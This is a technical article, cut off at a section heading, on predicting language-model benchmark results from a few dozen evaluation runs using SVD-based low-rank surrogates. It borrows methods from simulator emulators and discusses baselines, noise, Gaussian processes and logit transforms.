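# Predicting an AI model's benchmark results from a few dozen evaluation runs with a low-rank surrogate

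## The prediction problem and the mathematics it needs

A surrogate is a statistical model that takes little compute to run. Researchers fit it to a few runs of a system that takes much more, then use it to predict the results of other runs. Scientists who work with slow computer simulations rely heavily on surrogates, which they usually call emulators. Gopalan and Wikle (2021), in *A higher-order singular value decomposition tensor emulator for spatio-temporal simulators*, describe an emulator as a function that mimics the simulator's output and takes less compute to evaluate. A common method is to compress the outputs of the runs with the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, and train a small model to predict the compressed values. Lu and Ricciuto (2019), in *Efficient surrogate modeling methods for large-scale Earth system models*, emulated an ecosystem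 model this way with only 20 simulations.

Testing a large language model poses a similar problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. An evaluation run tests one model, in one fixed configuration, on a whole set of items. Runs are expensive, developers do many of them, and different models tend to have similar results. The emulator method may therefore work here too. We would test a few dozen models in full, find the few patterns that account for most of their results, then run a new model on a few items and predict the rest. Such a surrogate is called "low-rank" because its rank, the number of patterns it keeps, is small.

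### What a full evaluation costs

Developers now release frontier models with scores on 40 or more benchmarks, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, after running the same tests many times to compare training settings and choose a version to ship. Testing costs the most for agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of testing three frontier models as of June 2026. One pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, cost between $715 and $935, and one pass over its multimodal counterpart cost up to $2,270. A team that retests its agent after each change may pay this dozens of times.

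Evaluation costs vary greatly between set-ups. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a range of $7.80 to $2,829 for one run of GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks, and about $9,500 for PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a more typical figure, a median of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Costs also differ between items, so the price of running fifty items depends on which ones are chosen. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) found that the average item in one table-reasoning task cost 60 times as much to run as a multiple-choice question about world religions.

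*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on the subject, defines the general problem as estimating a model's full result from a run on a subset of the items. A recovery rule produces the estimate from the subset results and whatever else is known. The estimate must be within a tolerance ε of the full result, and the total cost must be lower than that of the full evaluation. Total cost matters for surrogates because they learn from full runs. If nobody has published those runs, someone must pay for them, and a surrogate fitted to 30 new runs must replace more than 30 later runs of the same price before it saves money.

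### Three things to predict

The easiest target to predict is a benchmark's average score, because errors on individual items partly cancel. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 items correctly. A predictor that gives every item an 80% chance of success gets the average exactly right but gives no information about which 100 items the model fails.

Predicting the result on each item is harder. Krumdick and colleagues define this target as the probability that a given model answers a given item correctly. It has to be a probability because many models answer the same question differently on different attempts, and that randomness limits how accurate any predictor can be. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a benchmark where the chance of a correct answer is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across items. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is then 1/4, of which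 differences between items contribute 1/12 and randomness between attempts contributes 1/6. Even a predictor that had every probability exactly right would therefore still have two thirds of the squared error of one that always guessed one half.

The output itself, the text a model writes or the sequence of actions an agent takes, is the hardest to predict. Grading discards most of the information in it. Two models that both score 0 on an item may have failed in different ways, one by refusing to answer and the other by inventing a source, but a table of zeros and ones doesn't record the difference. Applying linear algebra to outputs also requires first choosing how to turn them into numbers.

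### The tables

A response matrix has one row per evaluation run and one column per item, and each cell holds the result, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Cells can also hold fractions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at the command line, each agent attempts each of 89 tasks five times, and the cell records the share of successes. The dataset that Krumdick and colleagues released is a response matrix with no gaps, covering 65 models and 109,564 items, or about 7.1 million cells.

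A score matrix has one row per model and one column per benchmark, and each cell holds a model's score on the whole benchmark. It is much smaller than a response matrix, and public sources leave many of its cells empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and could fill 2,604 of the 11,172 cells, or 23.3%. Averaging a benchmark's columns in a response matrix gives its column in a score matrix, but the averages are not enough to recover the individual responses.

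*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the term "source models" for models with full results and "target models" for those with results on only a few items. The surrogate is fitted to the source models' results. The probes are the few items, or the few benchmarks in a score matrix, for which the target model has results, and the task is to fill in the rest of its row.

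The columns are related because many items test overlapping abilities, and the prediction depends on this. Ling and colleagues cite evidence from several widely used benchmarks that fewer than 20% of the items can give results close to those of the full set.

### The singular value decomposition

Given a complete table A with m rows (runs) and n columns (items or benchmarks), the first step is to subtract each column's mean. Each cell then shows how far a run is above or below that column's average. Zeng and Papailiopoulos explain that without this step, the leading pattern would partly reflect the average score level that all the models share, instead of only how they differ.

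The SVD then writes the table as a product of three others:

A = U S V^T

The rows of V^T are the components. Each is a pattern across the columns, such as "high on everything" or "high on coding and low on long documents". S is zero except along its diagonal, which holds the singular values in descending order. The larger a singular value, the more of the table its component accounts for. U holds the runs' relative weights on each component, and multiplying U by S scales these weights into coefficients. Each coefficient measures how strongly one run shows one pattern. A run's row in the table is the sum of the components, each multiplied by that run's coefficient for it.

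Truncation to rank K keeps the K largest singular values and drops the rest:

A ≈ U_K S_K V_K^T

Here U_K has m rows and K columns, S_K is K by K, and V_K^T has K rows and n columns. Multiplying a run's row by V_K compresses it to K coefficients. Multiplying those coefficients by V_K^T and adding back the column means expands them into a full row. Gopalan and Wikle mention earlier simulator studies in which three components captured more than 99% of the variation. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's score matrix, the first component tracks general capability, and all 133 benchmarks contribute to it with the same sign.

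The entire reduction in evaluation runs comes from this compression. A target model in a table the size of Krumdick's has 109,564 unknown results. If three components are enough, it has only three unknown coefficients, which a few dozen probes may well determine. An emulator gets its coefficients from the simulator's input settings. For a new language model, they can come from the probe results instead.

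Having only a few dozen runs also limits what the surrogate can predict. After we subtract the column means, m runs yield at most m − 1 components, however many columns the table has. Thirty source runs on 10,000 items therefore give at most 29 components, and every prediction the surrogate makes is a weighted sum of those components added to the column means.

Lu and Ricciuto point out that truncation is attractive because no other table of rank K comes closer to A in total squared error, the sum over all cells of the squared difference. But total squared error gives most weight to whatever varies most. With 50 runs, the column for an item that half of them get right contributes 12.5 to the total. The column for an item that only one run fails contributes 0.98, so a component devoted to that one failure will be among the first that truncation drops. The guarantee also applies only to the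 existing table, so it doesn't cover the row of a model that was not in it.

### A small example

The scores of three runs on four benchmarks differ from the column means by the following amounts, in percentage points. The last row is for a new model, which has been measured only on the first benchmark.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | +10 | +20 | +10 | +20 |
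| Run 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 | −10 | −20 | −10 | −20 |
| New run | +5 (measured) | +10 (predicted) | +5 (predicted) | +10 (predicted) |

One component, (1, 2, 1, 2), fits all three source runs exactly, with coefficients 10, 0 and −10. (The SVD scales each component to length one, which makes the coefficients about 31.6, 0 and −31.6 but doesn't change the predictions.) The new run's +5 on the first benchmark implies a coefficient of 5, so the surrogate predicts (5, 10, 5, 10).

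Now suppose the new run's true value on benchmark 4 is −10, perhaps because the model refuses to answer many of its questions. The surrogate's prediction is off by 20 points, and the probe doesn't reveal the error, because one coefficient can fit one measurement perfectly whatever happens on benchmark 4. Probing benchmarks 2 and 3 as well might not help, since the model could score exactly +10 and +5 there. A higher rank wouldn't help either, because the source runs contain no second pattern; benchmark 4 moves in step with benchmark 2 in all three. Only running benchmark 4 would expose the error, though a source run in which the two benchmarks had not moved together would have given some warning.

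### The average a surrogate has to beat

There is a much simpler way to estimate a benchmark score. Draw n items at random, run the target model on them and report the average. For right-or-wrong items the standard error of that average, roughly the typical size of its miss, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the model's true accuracy. With 50 items and a true accuracy of 80% this comes to √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 5.7 percentage points, in line with the average misses of just under five points that Zhang and colleagues measured on real benchmarks. A 95% interval, at 1.96 standard errors either side, would run from about 69% to 91%. That is too wide to separate most competing models. Halving the error takes four times as many items, so 200 items bring it to 2.8 points.

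Miller warns that related items, such as several questions about one passage, carry less information than the same number of independent ones; on one reading benchmark, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such error bars, which are based on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. For example, a model that answers all 50 items correctly gets an estimated standard error of zero, yet a model with a true accuracy of 95% would also get all 50 right about one time in thirteen.

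Still, the random sample is a strong baseline. It needs no source models, and its average is an unbiased estimate of any target model's score. A surrogate that uses 50 probes is therefore worth building only if it predicts better than the average of 50 random items. This comparison applies only to average scores on a benchmark that the target model has partly run. A random sample of one benchmark's items gives no estimate for a different benchmark, and it gives the same prediction for every unmeasured item. For predicting other benchmarks or individual items, the simplest baseline is the column mean, which predicts that the target model will match the source models' average.

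## How an emulator is built from twenty simulator runs

Lu and Ricciuto built their emulator for a simplified version of the land model in a US Earth system model. This simulator calculates how much carbon plants take up from the air. They ran it for deciduous forests in the eastern United States, at 1,422 places over 30 years, so each run produces 42,660 yearly values. A run takes about 24 hours on one processor, which is fast for this kind of model but too slow for their eventual purpose. They want to adjust the simulator's parameters until its output matches field measurements, which requires trying a very large number of settings.

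The researchers varied eight of the simulator's 49 parameters, the ones that had mattered most in an earlier sensitivity analysis. These included the ratio of carbon to nitrogen in leaves and the day length at which trees begin to shut down for the autumn. For each run, they drew a random value for each of the eight from a fixed range. They made 2,000 runs in parallel, fitted the emulator to 20 of them and tested it on 1,000 others.

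### The steps

1. Put the 20 runs in a table with 20 rows and 42,660 columns, and compute its SVD.
2. Keep the first five components, and multiply the table by V_5 to reduce each run to five coefficients.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the five coefficients from the eight parameters.
4. For a new parameter setting, run the network and multiply its five outputs by V_5^T. This gives predictions for all 42,660 values.

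The network in the third step has two hidden layers of ten nodes each. Every node takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the mean squared error on the 20 runs, and takes about four seconds.

### Accuracy with and without the SVD

Lu and Ricciuto measure accuracy with the coefficient of determination, R². For one output it is

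R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

where y_i is the simulator's value in test run i, ŷ_i is the emulator's prediction and ȳ is the average of the y_i. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Predicting the average every time gives 0, so R² measures the improvement over the column-mean baseline. Predictions worse than that give a negative value.

The emulator's average R² on the test runs was 0.83 with one component and 0.93 with five. At 0.93, the mean squared error is 7% of the variance between runs, so a typical error is about a quarter of a standard deviation (√0.07 ≈ 0.26). For comparison, networks were also trained to predict all 42,660 outputs directly.

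| Surrogate | Simulator runs | Weights and constants | R² on test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, 1 component, 10-node layers | 20 | 211 | 0.83 |
| SVD, 5 components, 10-node layers | 20 | 255 | 0.93 |
| No SVD, 10-node layers | 20 | about 469,000 | 0.05 |
| No SVD, 100-node layers | 50 | 4.3 million | 0.73 |
| No SVD, 100-node layers | 100 | 4.3 million | 0.89 |
| No SVD, 100-node layers | 200 | 4.3 million | 0.95 |

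Without the SVD, the small network did barely better than the column means. The larger network couldn't be trained stably on 20 runs with any of the settings tried, and it needed nearly 200 runs to match the emulator. At 24 hours per run, that means nearly 200 days of processor time instead of 20.

The last layer of the network accounts for most of this gap. The three sets of connections have 90, 110 and 55 weights and constants, or 255 in total, when the network has five outputs. With 42,660 outputs and 100-node layers, the last set alone has 4.3 million. Twenty runs are very little data for fitting so many numbers by gradient descent, the step-by-step method that adjusts the weights.

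Lu and Ricciuto attribute the R² of 0.05 to a network too simple for the task, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the small direct network's output layer is linear, as is usual for this kind of prediction, it could represent the same function as the emulator, because its last layer could contain the five components, suitably weighted, but training didn't find that solution. In the emulator, the SVD computes the 213,300 entries of the five components directly from the table, so gradient descent has to fit only the 255 numbers in the emulator's small network. The tenfold saving is therefore relative to networks trained without the SVD, and other ways of predicting many outputs might come closer to the emulator's performance.

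The choice of five components came partly from the singular values. The first five components hold 97% of the "information" in the table, which Lu and Ricciuto define as the sum of the first five singular values divided by the sum of all of them. Variance depends on the squares of the singular values, but they equate this unsquared share with the share of variance, and *Response to Reviewers' Comments on Manuscript gmd-2018-327*, their reply to the journal's referees, repeats the point. If a table has singular values of 10 and 5, followed by five of 1, the first two make up 75% of the sum but 96% of the sum of squares. The squared share of the leading components is never smaller than the unsquared one, so the five components hold at least 97% by the usual measure too. However, the steps Lu and Ricciuto describe don't include subtracting the column means, so part of that 97% may be the average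 pattern that all 20 runs share.

### Two sources of error

An emulator of this kind can go wrong in two places. The components may be unable to reproduce the new run, or the network may predict the wrong coefficients. Write y for the run's true row and ŷ for the prediction (both with the column means subtracted, if the surrogate uses them). The run's true coefficients are c = V_K^T y, and ĉ are the predicted ones. Then

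‖y − ŷ‖² = ‖y − V_K c‖² + ‖c − ĉ‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the part of the run that lies outside the kept components, which no choice of coefficients can recover. The second is the coefficient error. The two simply add up, because the components are at right angles to everything outside them. *Dimension reduction for derivative-informed operator learning* (2025) proves a split of this kind for a broader class of surrogates.

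The four-benchmark example in the previous section shows the split. The surrogate predicted (5, 10, 5, 10) and the truth was (5, 10, 5, −10), a squared error of 400. The best prediction that its one component allows is (1, 2, 1, 2), which still has a squared error of 240 that only another component could have reduced. The other 160 comes from the wrong coefficient, and a better estimate of the coefficient could have removed it.

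Adding a component shrinks the first term or leaves it unchanged. It also gives the network another coefficient to predict, and the error in that prediction adds to the second term. The total falls only if the network predicts the new coefficient more accurately than always guessing zero would. Later components in a 20-run table are small and often reflect peculiarities of one or two runs. Twenty runs are then too few to learn how their coefficients depend on eight parameters.

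Lu and Ricciuto tried 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 components and found that accuracy barely changed after five. They conclude that by then the network's error had become larger than the error from truncation, and that more components would help only with more training runs.

However, the 97% figure describes the 20 training runs, and the emulator has to reproduce new runs, which components computed from the training runs fit less well. *Randomized neural operator for parametric PDEs* (2026) therefore uses three terms in its error bound: truncation error, the error from estimating the components with a limited number of runs, and the network's error. According to *Operator Surrogates* (2026), a review of such methods, the general bound on the second term falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. This bound is the same whichever model predicts the coefficients.

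Anyone with test runs can measure how much this matters by computing the first term of the split on them. Lu and Ricciuto don't report that term, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 7% comes from the components and how much from the coefficients. The same calculation would work for language models, because the first term doesn't depend on how the coefficients are predicted.

### Which runs provide a fair test

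Training a network involves choices that can't be made from the training error, such as when to stop and how many nodes to use. The usual solution is to hold back some runs for validation and choose the settings that predict them best. Lu and Ricciuto held back six of their 20 runs (30%) and used the other 14 to adjust the weights.

As they describe the procedure, though, they reshuffled the 20 runs before every pass through the data (an "epoch") and used the last six as the validation set for that pass. *Response to Reviewers' Comments on Manuscript gmd-2018-327* confirms this. Each run therefore has a 30% chance of being left out of training in any one pass, and about a 0.2% chance of being left out of all the first five. Training could last up to 800 passes, and after the first few the network has trained on practically all the runs used to validate it. They take the close agreement between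 training and validation error as a sign of a good fit, but under this procedure the two would tend to agree even if the network had merely memorised the 20 runs.

The 1,000 test runs played no part in training, so they provide an independent check. They also seem to have been used to compare the five ranks, but with so many runs and so few options, that can hardly have inflated the result. A team with only 20 runs would need a better way to choose a network. That choice matters a lot. In a search over 100 combinations of layer sizes and learning rate, R² on the test runs ranged from 0.66 to 0.93, and only 32 combinations exceeded 0.90. The combination with the lowest validation error also did best on the test runs, but Lu and Ricciuto warn that this won't always happen, especially when the new cases differ a lot from the validation data.

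The test runs also came from the same parameter ranges as the training runs. An R² of 0.93 is therefore evidence about interpolation only.

### Where the emulator fails

The emulator's R² averaged 0.93 across the 1,422 places, but it was below 0.90 at about 100 of them and 0.79 at the coldest. The highest R² was 0.96, at a place near a lake that moderates the temperature.

At the cold northern places, some parameter settings kill the vegetation, so a small change in the parameters can drop carbon uptake to zero. A network trained on 20 runs tends to fit a smooth curve through this jump, which makes its predictions wrong on both sides. Truncation may increase the error by discarding patterns confined to a few places with low uptake, since they contribute little to the total squared error.

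Grouping the results by year hides all of this. Averaged over all places, R² was between 0.93 and 0.94 in each of the 30 years, because every year's average includes the same few places with low R².

Lu and Ricciuto tried two remedies. One was to restrict the parameters to the region where vegetation survives everywhere. With 20 runs from that region, the average R² rose to 0.98. At the coldest place it rose from 0.79 to 0.97, and at a place that already had 0.96 it rose to 0.99. This remedy needs only 20 runs, but the test runs came from the restricted region too, which made the prediction problem easier. The emulator gives no usable prediction for settings that kill the forest, and someone has to know where the boundary lies before using it. A full solution would need a second surrogate for the other region and a rule for deciding which one applies.

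The other remedy was to keep the full parameter ranges and use more runs. The average R² rose from 0.93 with 20 runs to 0.98 with 200 and 0.993 with 1,000, where it was 0.96 at the worst place. Of the two remedies, this is the one that deals with jumps if they are a real part of the behaviour to be predicted, but it gives up most of the reduction in runs that made the emulator attractive.

### Gaussian processes and their uncertainty

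The network gives a single number for each coefficient, without an estimate of its error. The main alternative is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the unknown function as random and assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs. *Computer Model Calibration Using High-Dimensional Output* (Higdon, Gattiker and colleagues, 2008) combines it with the SVD by subtracting the mean, computing the components and fitting a separate Gaussian process to each coefficient.

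The model needs a rule for how strongly the coefficients at two parameter settings x and x′ are correlated. A common one, equivalent to the rule that Higdon and colleagues use, is

r(x, x′) = exp(−Σ_j θ_j (x_j − x′_j)²)

Identical settings have a correlation of 1, and the correlation falls towards 0 as the settings move apart. Each θ_j is estimated from the data. A large θ_j means the coefficient changes quickly with parameter j, and a θ_j of zero means parameter j has no effect on the coefficient.

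For a new setting, let k be the list of its correlations with the training runs, R the table of correlations among those runs, and w the runs' values of the coefficient. If σ² is the coefficient's overall variance, the prediction and its variance are

mean = k^T R⁻¹ w

variance = σ²(1 − k^T R⁻¹ k)

With a single training run whose coefficient is w, the Gaussian process predicts a mean of rw and a variance of σ²(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the new setting and that run, and σ² is the variance before any runs are seen. If the new setting is close to the run, with r = 0.9, the prediction is 0.9w and its standard deviation is 0.44σ. If it is far away, with r = 0.1, the prediction is 0.1w and the standard deviation is almost the full σ. So when a Gaussian process has no relevant runs, its prediction returns to the average and its uncertainty grows, whereas a neural network extrapolates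 without indicating that its prediction is less certain.

Multiplying by the components turns the variances of the coefficients into a variance for every output. That variance includes the error in the coefficients but not the error from dropping components. To account for the dropped components, Zhang, Lin and Ranjan (2018), in *A Sequential Design Approach for Calibrating a Dynamic Population Growth Model*, add a constant to the variance of each output, which they estimate mainly from what the kept components miss in the training runs. Another option is to keep every component. The extra components do little harm, because if the model fails to capture how a minor coefficient depends on the parameters, the predicted coefficient stays near zero and its variance stays high.

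Higdon and colleagues' first example is a simulation of explosives crushing a steel cylinder inwards. They ran it 36 times, varying three inputs. Each run gave the cylinder's inner radius at 520 combinations of time and angle, and three components accounted for 98.9%, 0.9% and 0.1% of the variation. They say the method suits problems with fewer than 200 runs. They had used it with up to 25 inputs, but consider more than 100 inputs beyond its scope.

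Inverting R becomes slow when there are many runs, because the computation grows with the cube of the matrix's size. Hutchings, Bingham and Lawrence (2024), in *Fast Emulation and Modular Calibration for Simulators with Functional Response*, estimate that one earlier calibration with 1,000 runs took up to ten days of computing. They developed a faster approximation for a set of 20,000 runs. With a few dozen runs, the inversion takes negligible time.

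Accuracy is usually not a strong reason to prefer one method over another. *Autocalibration of the E3SM version 2 atmosphere model using a PCA-based surrogate* (2023) compares four ways of predicting the coefficients for a climate simulator. A polynomial did best, but a Gaussian process, a neural network and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) came close once tuned. Gopalan and Wikle note that coefficients often don't change smoothly with the inputs, and that a random forest may then be the better choice. The standard Gaussian process relies on smoothness for both its predictions and its uncertainty estimates, so it can be wrong and too confident near a jump like the one at the coldest forest sites.

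### Emulators in 2025 and 2026

Current studies follow the same steps, mostly with Gaussian processes and with more than 20 runs. In *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification*, Shin, Kale and Howland (2026) emulated a weather model, varying six parameters in its treatment of turbulence. Their analysis needed about 100,000 evaluations, so they used emulators trained on several hundred runs instead of the model itself. They kept all the components and tested the emulators on the 20% of runs left out of training. When they varied the number of training runs, the errors levelled off at about 100 runs.

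Emulators are still trained on small sets of runs. *Tensor-variate Gaussian process regression for efficient emulation of complex systems* (2025) compares emulators trained on 20 and on 50 runs of an influenza simulator, with 150 more runs for testing. Climate studies are usually limited to a few hundred runs, even though they may vary up to hundreds of parameters, according to *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026).

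Emulators still typically compress the simulator's outputs heavily. *Benchmarking Exact, GP-Emulated, and Simulation-Based Inference for Late-Time Cosmology* (2026) captures 99.9% of the variance with three components. *The shape of transverse momentum spectra in hybrid hydrodynamic models* (2026), a study of particle collisions, replaces 287 outputs with six coefficients. For runs left out of training, the correlation between its emulators' predictions and the actual results was above 0.99.

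*Longitudinal dynamics of large and small systems from a 3D Bayesian calibration* (Mankolli, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of particle collisions that shows how physicists handle outputs an emulator predicts badly. The team varied 20 parameters and made about 400 runs for each of two types of collision. They chose the settings with a Latin hypercube, which spreads each parameter's values evenly over its range, whereas Lu and Ricciuto drew theirs at random. Ten components per collision type captured well over 99% of the variance, and a separate Gaussian process predicted each component.

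They then compared the emulator's predicted uncertainty with its actual errors on validation runs, separately for each kind of measurement. The emulator's accuracy varied greatly between them. They excluded measurements from the calibration where the predicted uncertainty was significantly too small, including many measurements of finer patterns in how the particles flow outwards. For some later comparisons, they ran the full simulator instead of the emulator.

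## Arranging evaluation runs so that a surrogate can be fitted

Lu and Ricciuto's emulator predicts its five coefficients from eight parameters. Together with the simulator's fixed settings, these parameters determine the output, and the researchers can choose new values for each run. A trained language model has no similar short list of parameters, because its answers depend on billions of weights, and researchers can't directly set an ability such as coding to a chosen level. The SVD works the same way for language models, since it uses only the table of results, but the step that predicts the coefficients needs a different input.

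### Three substitutes for the simulator's inputs

The most direct substitute is the target model's own results on a few probes. Let y_P be those results minus the column means, and let V_P be the rows of V_K that belong to the probed items. The surrogate chooses the coefficients c that minimise

‖y_P − V_P c‖²

and expands them into a full row. This takes at least K probes, and usually many more because each result is noisy. It requires no information about how the developer trained the model. It does assume that the probes and the other items go together in the target model as they do in the source models.

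Known facts about a model, such as its size, training compute, family and settings, are closer to a simulator's parameters. They allow a prediction before the model has answered any questions, assuming that models alike in these respects get similar results. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 92 open models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, always guessing the median score gave an average error of 12.3 points. Predicting from the number of parameters and training tokens reduced the error to 4.0 points, and adding features such as the architecture and the mix of training data reduced it to 3.5. The typical error from running 50 random items is larger, at just under five points. On HumanEval, a coding test, the error was 6.9 points.

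However, the largest of these models had 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, so size alone separates many of them. Size would help much less among leading models of similar size, whose developers often don't disclose it. Liu and colleagues also warn that their method, an ensemble of decision trees, can't extrapolate beyond the sizes in the data.

Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, predicted final training loss, not benchmark scores, from the full training configuration, including the optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size. They fitted their predictor to 3,225 training runs, about a hundred times what we have here, and tested it on larger models that used up to ten times more compute. Its errors were 20–40% lower than those of a standard scaling law based on size and data alone. They used the scaling law to predict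 the main trend and trained the predictor only on the law's errors, an approach that may still be useful with a few dozen runs.

When the target model is still in training, its early results are available too. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models the configuration, the code and the first 20% of a training curve, and asked them to forecast the rest. On smooth loss curves, the best model was only slightly more accurate than a curve fitter that saw no configuration. Showing the forecaster related runs that had already finished cut its error on loss curves by 39%.

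For closed models, little more than a name and a release date may be available. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate a named system's accuracy on a benchmark from a few sample questions. Its estimates were about as accurate as those based on four to eight of the system's own graded answers. Some of this accuracy may come from memory of published results, since on benchmarks released after Claude's training cutoff, it ranked systems little better than their release dates did. The starting estimate stopped mattering after about seven graded answers, so it would add little to a few dozen probes.

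The third substitute is a set of features computed from the text a model writes. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) have every model answer the same few questions and use an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers. From these numbers they compute the distance between each pair of models, place the models on an eight-dimensional map that preserves those distances as well as possible, and fit a linear regression from map position to benchmark score. They prove that this can beat a plain sample of items if neighbours on the map have similar scores and every target model has source models close to it. A few dozen source models may be too few to satisfy the second condition.

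Text features contain information that grading discards. Ro, Cui and Abbasi-Asl (2026), in *From the Zoo to the BULLPEN*, tried to predict 20 properties of 260 open models, such as answer length, refusal rate and model family. On a scale where random features score 0, averaged answer embeddings had a mean skill of 0.48, compared with 0.27 for the leading 32 components of the models' right-or-wrong results. Features can also come from the probabilities that models assign to fixed texts, as in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026), which covers 438 models, but this requires access to those probabilities.

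### Which runs to put in the table

Thirty evaluation runs could cover thirty different models, thirty checkpoints of one model, or one model under thirty prompts. Each choice produces a different table, which can be used to answer a different question.

Runs of different models are the right choice for predicting a new release, because the components then describe how models differ. Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, suit a team that wants to predict the rest of a training run. Their natural input is the training step, but predicting a later checkpoint is always extrapolation, and neighbouring checkpoints differ very little. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Randomness in the models' answers contributed about six times as much to the standard error as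 the choice of questions did. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints made the difference between the two runs much clearer.

Running one model under different settings is closest to the simulator case, because researchers can set the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks its words), the number of worked examples in the prompt and the reasoning budget. They could train a network or Gaussian process to predict the coefficients from these settings, as in an emulator. The surrogate would apply only to that model, but the settings can matter a lot. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models under 32 prompt configurations, and for one small model the number of worked examples explained 73% of the variance in accuracy across these configurations. Researchers can also vary the prompt's content. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations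 in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) puts up to 50 different sentences about the statistician R. A. Fisher before the same questions and treats each resulting version of Llama as a separate model.

The same evaluation data can be arranged to compare models or to study prompts. PromptEval, a dataset that Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025) use in *N²-Bench*, covers 15 models, 57 MMLU subjects and 100 prompt templates. Averaging over the templates gives a table with one row per model, while taking a single model's results gives a table with one row per template. Stacking the results for every model and template gives 1,500 rows, but still only 15 models from which to learn how models differ.

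### Why M runs give at most M − 1 components

This limit comes from subtracting the column means. Every column then sums to zero, so the last row equals minus the sum of the others. Every component is therefore a weighted sum of the other rows. With two runs, for example, the only component is the difference between them.

If all the source runs agree on an item, its column contains only zeros after centring, so every component is zero for that item too. For example, if all 30 source models pass an item, the surrogate predicts that every target model will pass it, regardless of the probe results.

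The limit also makes small tables look simpler than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two components explained 95.9% of the variance in a complete table of six models and 13 benchmarks. Six centred rows allow only five components, so the largest two would explain at least 40% even in a table of random numbers. The 95.9% is far higher, but we can't tell from six models how many more patterns a varied set of 60 would have.

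### Noise in the entries

A model's overall score can stay the same while its results on individual items change. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 computer-use tasks. The model passed 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks passed in one run and failed in the other.

The share of changed results lets us estimate how predictable a single run can be. If a model passes a task with probability p, two independent runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single result. In this example, the average variance due to chance is therefore 0.173/2, or about 0.087. The total variance of the results across tasks is 0.525 × 0.475, or about 0.249. So about 35% of the variation is random, and even predictions based on the exact value of every p would have an R² across tasks of only about 0.65. Averaging five attempts at each task would cut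 the variance due to chance to about 0.017 and raise the maximum R² to about 0.90.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, doesn't make results repeatable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks still changed result between two such runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that whole-benchmark scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs of the same agent. Results also vary for more capable models. *SWE-Proof* (2026) repeated its tests four times with Opus 4.8. The overall rates were stable to within a point, but on about half the items the model wrote a faithful specification in some runs and not in others.

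Repeating runs leaves fewer for testing additional source models. With 30 runs, testing 10 models three times each and averaging the repeats gives at most 9 components, while testing 30 models once each gives up to 29 noisier ones. It is probably sensible to test most models once and repeat a few runs to estimate how much noise limits prediction accuracy.

### Scores near 0 and 100

A weighted sum of components can easily predict a score of 104%. The difference between 98% and 99% also means more than the difference between 50% and 51%, because it halves the number of failures. The logit transform deals with both problems by replacing a percentage score s with

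z = ln(s/(100 − s))

The logit z of a score s is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. After predicting z, we convert it back with s = 100/(1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 100.

The logit transform magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. The standard error of the transformed score z is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n items and accuracy p. With 50 items, that is 0.28 at 50% accuracy but 1.0 at 98%. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 would become infinite, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos first move them slightly inwards. The size of this shift matters, because a perfect score has a z of 6.9 if moved to 99.9% but 4.6 if moved to 99%. They then rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate the fit. For ratings that aren't percentages, they skip the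 logit but still rescale.

A single pass-or-fail result is always 0 or 1, and the logit is infinite at both values. We can either apply the SVD directly to the zeros and ones or model the logit of the underlying probability of passing, as item response theory does.

### Duplicates and gaps

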